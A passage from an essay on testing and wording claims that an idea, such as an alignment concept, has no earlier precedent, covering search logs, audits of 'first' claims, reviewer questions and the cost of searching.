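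The whole idea has several elements, so it belongs near the bottom of the range, at about 40%. Suppose that Carlier and Davidson had a 30% chance of finding a full match if one existed, and that a search in the other vocabularies had a 50% chance of finding one they missed.

| Probability that a full match exists | Starting at 40% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 40% | 80% |
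| After Carlier and Davidson's search | 32% | 74% |
| After trying the other vocabularies | 19% | 58% |

All of these inputs are illustrative, and 50% may be too high, because one or two works stand for each literature in the chart. Anyone trying to lower the final figures could next search game theorists' research on players with unequal computing power. Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet's 1989 article, subtitled "The Tyranny of the Weak", studies repeated games between a player with limited rationality and one without those limits. It shows that the limited player can sometimes do better because of the limitation.

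## Wording the claim and judging someone else's

Authors often claim that a finding or idea is the first of its kind. Researchers have counted these priority claims and measured how much earlier work authors leave out. But nobody appears to have published a study that checked a sample of these claims against earlier work and reported what share were false.

### What audits of published papers have measured

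*A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) measured how often reports of clinical trials cite earlier trials. It examined 1,523 trials from 227 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of several trials. For each trial, it measured the share of earlier trials that the report cited, counting only trials in the same meta-analysis that were more than a year older. The median share was 21%. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five such predecessors, 23% cited none of them and another 23% cited only one. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many were available.

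A report can leave out an earlier trial without claiming to be the first, so this is not an error rate for priority claims. Robinson and Goodman could not tell why authors left trials out. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing, adds that people who write meta-analyses may take a more inclusive view of the literature than people who run trials. Even so, trials of the same treatment usually share its name and appear in the same databases, so they are much easier to find than a precedent in another discipline. The fact that a paper cites little earlier work is poor evidence that little exists.

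*Prevalence of the Statement “to Our Knowledge” and Similar Paraphrases*, by Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo, reports that 21.7% of 4,488 articles published in six leading medical journals from 2020 to 2024 contained "to our knowledge" or a similar phrase. The rate ranged from 1.3% in the New England Journal of Medicine to 48.4% in PLOS Medicine. The true figures are probably higher, since the study's automated search found only about two thirds of the cases in a small test. The team also read all 166 research articles in The Lancet for 2024 and found the phrase in 81.

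They also report that the share of articles with such phrases fell from 37.4% in 2018 to 7.6% in 2024, after two veterinary journals began advising authors to replace them with a scoping search, a quick survey of the literature. Some authors may have deleted the phrase without doing the search, so the fall doesn't show that authors knew the literature better.

*Self-promotion and the need to be first in science* (2021) found 42,585 claims to be "the first" in the titles and abstracts of 742,993 articles in ecology and related fields, or about 5.7 per 100 articles. The share rose steadily over time, but the study didn't check whether the claims were true. *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature*, which classified papers partly by novelty, acknowledges that it could not correct for authors who overstated it.

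The evidence that some claims to be first are false comes from single cases. *Citation Etiquette in Biomedical Publications* (Summers and Kaminski, 2002) describes a 1989 report of a ruptured spleen in a patient taking the drug streptokinase. The 1989 team called the case the first "to our knowledge", but another team had published one in 1977. Summers and Kaminski found the earlier case by searching the MEDLINE database for "streptokinase" and "splenic rupture". It was also in the printed index for 1978, so the 1989 team could have found it too.

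No one seems to have audited priority claims in computer science or machine learning, though two projects have collected material that an audit could use. In *OpenNovelty*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for earlier work contradicting a paper's claimed contributions, and ran it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They say it can find closely related papers that authors may have overlooked, but they had not yet compared its judgements with experts'.

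Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, used ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023 to find cases where a reviewer named an earlier paper that already contained one of a submission's contributions. They kept 160 cases with enough related papers for a test. Because they chose only disputed cases, the sample can't show how often authors' claims are wrong. The conference accepted 62 of the 160 papers, so a precedent for one contribution often did not prevent acceptance.

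### Matching the wording to the search

A reader can't tell from "to our knowledge" whether the author searched for a week or didn't search. The wordings below make that clear, along with what the reader can check.

| Wording | Work behind it | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not search for earlier work." | None | Nothing, but the reader knows not to assume that the idea is new |
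| "We found none under these terms: …" | A keyword search of named databases | Whether other fields would use those terms |
| "We found none by keyword, citation and meaning-based search in economics and law." | All three kinds of search in each field | The queries and seed papers, and whether a likely field is missing |
| "Three contract theorists and two scholars of agency law knew of none." | A description of the idea, without its name, sent to each person | Whether these were the right people and whether the description was fair |
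| "We found no full match. The nearest relatives are A, which lacks the second element, and B, which lacks the fourth." | An element chart, and a reading of A and B in the original | Whether A and B really lack those elements |

The last wording is the most useful because A and B give the reader another field's vocabulary and seed papers for a citation search. A and B may also help someone who doesn't care about novelty, since a partial match can contain most of a solution.

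A claim of no precedent is easiest to refute when the author names the closest known work and states what it lacks, as in "B lacks the fourth element." Anyone can check that by reading B, whereas "we found none" only describes a search and stays true even if somebody later finds a precedent. A specialist who sees B named as the closest work may also know of something closer. Few people would search a whole discipline to test somebody else's claim, but many would correct a mistake about a paper they know well.

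Naming related work doesn't make up for a poor search, so the author should also say how they searched. They can then use the updating formula to reach a conclusion such as "we put the chance of an undiscovered full match at 20 to 35%". This separates what they did from what they believe, and a reader who disagrees with their starting probability can substitute another.

Closely related earlier work should appear in the same sentence as the claim or the one after it, because people who repeat a claim tend to drop its qualifications. Richard Phelps describes an example in *A Groundbreaking, Unprecedented, Never-Before-Seen Discovery—That’s Been Noted for Decades*, published by Minding the Campus. A 2024 article in the Journal of Ethology claimed the first evidence that one species, the California ground squirrel, repeatedly hunts and eats adult vertebrates in nature. It cited a 1993 article,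 "Squirrels as Predators", and explained why that work fell short. A news headline later said that people had seen squirrels hunting and eating animals for the first time, though Phelps found the 1993 article in less than ten minutes.

### A search log for one day's work

PRISMA-S, published in 2021, is a standard for reporting the literature searches behind systematic reviews. Its 16 items include the databases, the full queries, any limits on language or date, citation searches, people contacted, the date of each search and the number of records found. It also covers trial registries, ready-made search filters, whether another specialist reviewed the queries, and how the team removed duplicates. Someone working alone on an alignment idea can usually leave out these last four.

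PRISMA-S covers how people search, not how they judge what they find, so a log for a no-precedent claim needs some additions. A short version would record:

1. the idea in plain words, its elements, and whose definition it follows
2. each database or search tool, with the date and, for a language model, the version
3. every query, copied exactly, with any limits on language or year
4. how many results came back and how many the searcher read
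5. the seed papers, directions and number of rounds of any citation search
6. the people asked, their fields and their answers
7. the nearest relatives and other rejected candidates, with match grades
8. the fields not searched, and why the search stopped

This fits into an eight-hour day if the searcher keeps to two or three disciplines. The element chart and translation table might take two hours. Reading 300 abstracts at 120 an hour takes another two and a half hours. If the language-model search and the citation search take an hour each, the searcher has an hour and a half left to read the best candidates and finish the log. The searcher should write to specialists as soon as the description is ready, since their replies may take days.

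Here is one row of a crosswalk. The coinage, the searches and the economist are invented, but Andrei Shleifer's article is real. It shows how a regulator can get local monopolies to cut their costs by basing each one's price on the costs of similar firms.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Idea | "Borrowed diligence" (2026): an agent makes a costly effort only while an overseer compares it with a diligent peer |
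| Elements | (1) The agent would rather not make the effort. (2) The overseer judges it against a peer. (3) It makes the effort while this lasts. (4) It stops once the peer is gone. |
| Keyword search | EconLit, 2 December 2026: "relative performance evaluation" AND effort. English only, any year. 340 results, first 200 read |
| Other searches | A language model, same day, given the description without the name: six works suggested, one of which did not exist. No citation search |
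| People | One labour economist, who knew of nothing on element 4 |
| Nearest relative | Shleifer (1985), "A Theory of Yardstick Competition": partial match, lacks element 4 |
| Not searched | Law, psychology, sociology |
| Stopped because | Time ran out. "Yardstick competition", a term from Shleifer's title, still to be searched |
| Wording | "No full match found in economics by one keyword query and a language-model search. Nearest relative: Shleifer (1985), which lacks element 4." |

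Someone who knows about British utilities could improve this entry in minutes. The water regulator for England and Wales compares regional companies, and the law on water mergers requires the competition authority to consider whether losing a company would harm those comparisons. This suggests that economists have probably written about what happens when a comparator disappears, though the statute itself isn't academic work. The entry's mention of Shleifer's article and its note on why the search stopped both point the reader in that direction.

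### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can go through the following questions in order and stop at the first one the author can't answer. The early ones take only a minute or two.

1. Is the claim about a word, a concept, a formal result or a body of research?
2. What are the elements of the idea, and did the author fix them before searching?
3. Which fields did the author search, and in whose vocabulary? Is the likeliest field among them?
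4. What are the nearest relatives, and do they really lack what the author says they lack?
5. Does the wording claim more than the search can support?

If the author answers all five well, the reviewer can spend half an hour searching one field using terms the author did not use. The ruptured spleen and squirrel cases show that a short search is sometimes enough.

Reviewers also need to avoid finding precedents that aren't there. Liu and colleagues tested this tendency in software that AI research systems use to reject unoriginal ideas. They rewrote 95 published papers as 380 new-looking proposals and gave each program a set of up to 20 papers that included the original. One program rejected all 380. It still rejected 359 when they removed the original from the set, so its rejections were almost no evidence that the set contained a precedent. It also rejected 96% of 400 ideas that had appeared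 only in later papers. Likewise, a critic who says "this is just the principal-agent problem" about every alignment idea will be right whenever there is a precedent, but that doesn't show that the critic can tell old ideas from new ones.

The team's own program, which compares a proposal with earlier work one contribution at a time, caught 367 of the 380 copies and rejected only 1.5% of the 400 later ideas. A version that combined the comparisons differently, rejecting a proposal whenever any central contribution seemed to have a match, wrongly rejected 57% of the later ideas. Reviewers should therefore say which element of an idea is old without rejecting the rest of the claim. The results may overstate the program's accuracy, because the same language model wrote the disguised proposals and gave the final verdicts, and every test supplied the candidate papers.

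### Who bears the burden of proof

Summers and Kaminski write that the responsibility for verifying a "first" belongs solely to the authors who claim it. That seems right for the search, since they chose to make the claim and know best what they mean by it. They need to describe a search that would have had a reasonable chance of finding a precedent, but they can't be expected to prove that none exists, because no search could do that.

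In the United States, a patent examiner who wants to reject an application has to make the initial case against it, and the applicant doesn't have to show that the invention is new. This works because the patent office employs people to search for earlier inventions. Alignment forums have no examiners, so if the author doesn't search for earlier work, probably nobody will.

Once the author has described a reasonable search, a critic who says the idea is old should name an earlier work that contains it. "Economists must have studied this" and a link to a page of search results are useful leads, but neither refutes the claim. The author should follow up specific leads, such as the name of a subfield or a term missing from the search log, but need not follow up a general suspicion.

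### Reporting a precedent so that others can check it

A critic who has found a precedent should give the full reference and page, quote a passage for each element of the claim that the precedent contains, list the elements it lacks, and propose a match grade. Zhang and colleagues' software follows a similar rule. To report that an earlier paper refutes a claim, it must quote matching passages from both papers. A separate program checks that the quotations are genuine, and the system withdraws the refutation if they fail. Zhang and colleagues accept that this rule will make the software miss some precedents, because they think a false accusation harms authors more than a missed precedent does. They also tell users to check every refutation by hand.

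The critic should also give the date each work first appeared. *PRISM* (2026) judges reviewers' comments on novelty using only papers published in or before the year of submission, to hold reviewers to what they could have known. A cut-off by year is too coarse for ideas that spread within weeks. An article from November is not a precedent for a forum post from March of the same year, although an earlier draft of the article might be.

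A grade matters because "this has been done" can mean several things. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) separates duplicates from substantial overlaps and merely incremental changes in its collection of reviewers' objections. Only a duplicate is clearly a full match, and a reviewer who calls an idea incremental has conceded that something in it is new.

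Software is not yet a good substitute for a person who knows the older work. In the 160 ICLR disputes, Liu and colleagues gave each program about 20 papers, including the one the reviewer had named. The most successful program picked that paper 47% of the time, but it also rejected about 80% of the proposals. Some of its other choices may have been reasonable, because reviewers name a paper they happen to know, and a closer one may exist.

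### Dating and revising blank entries

Each blank entry in a crosswalk should show whether anyone searched, with a date and a link to the search log. The date matters because existing precedents for an idea from 2019 can become easier to find as libraries scan more books and search tools improve, even though no new ones can appear.

A yearly check can be brief. The compiler searches for the coined term with the name of each likely field, looks at new citations of the most closely related work, and reads any comments on the entry. At 15 minutes per entry, a crosswalk with 40 blank entries would take ten hours a year. If the definition of the idea changes, the check takes more work, because candidates that failed under the old definition may pass under the new one.

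When somebody finds a precedent, the compiler should add it and keep the old verdict, with a line such as "Changed from 'none found' to 'partial match' on 5 March 2027, after a reader's comment." These corrections help people judge how reliable the other blank entries are. If readers have overturned six of 40, people should be cautious about the rest. The crosswalk's introduction should also give the expected number of errors, which is about eight if each of the 40 entries has a 20% chance of being wrong.

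### Whether this is worth a day

One objection is that most forum posts don't justify a day's search. Many take an afternoon to write, and few people build on them. If everyone had to document a search first, some people would stop posting ideas, and others would avoid mentioning older work in case someone asked how thoroughly they had looked.

For most posts the objection is correct, and the author can write "I did not search for earlier work". That takes a few seconds and invites readers to suggest some. Only authors who want to claim more need the longer procedure. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences tells its authors to leave out statements of novelty or priority. An ordinary paper loses little by this, because publication dates already show who came first. A crosswalk can't leave such statements out, because its purpose is to show which ideas have counterparts elsewhere.

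A search is worthwhile if it can be expected to save at least as much work as it takes. As a rough example, suppose that an idea has a 50% chance of having a precedent and that a day's search has a 50% chance of finding one if it exists. The search then has a 25% chance of success, so spending eight hours on it is worthwhile if finding the precedent would save people at least 32 hours in total. It could easily save that much for a research project that will occupy two people for six months, or for a glossary that hundreds of newcomers use to decide what to read, but it won't for a post that ten people skim.

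Software is making part of the search for precedents cheaper. In Liu and colleagues' test, the final verdict on each proposal cost about one cent. But the program started with a list of candidates, and most of the work is choosing which fields to search and reading unfamiliar papers closely enough to grade them.
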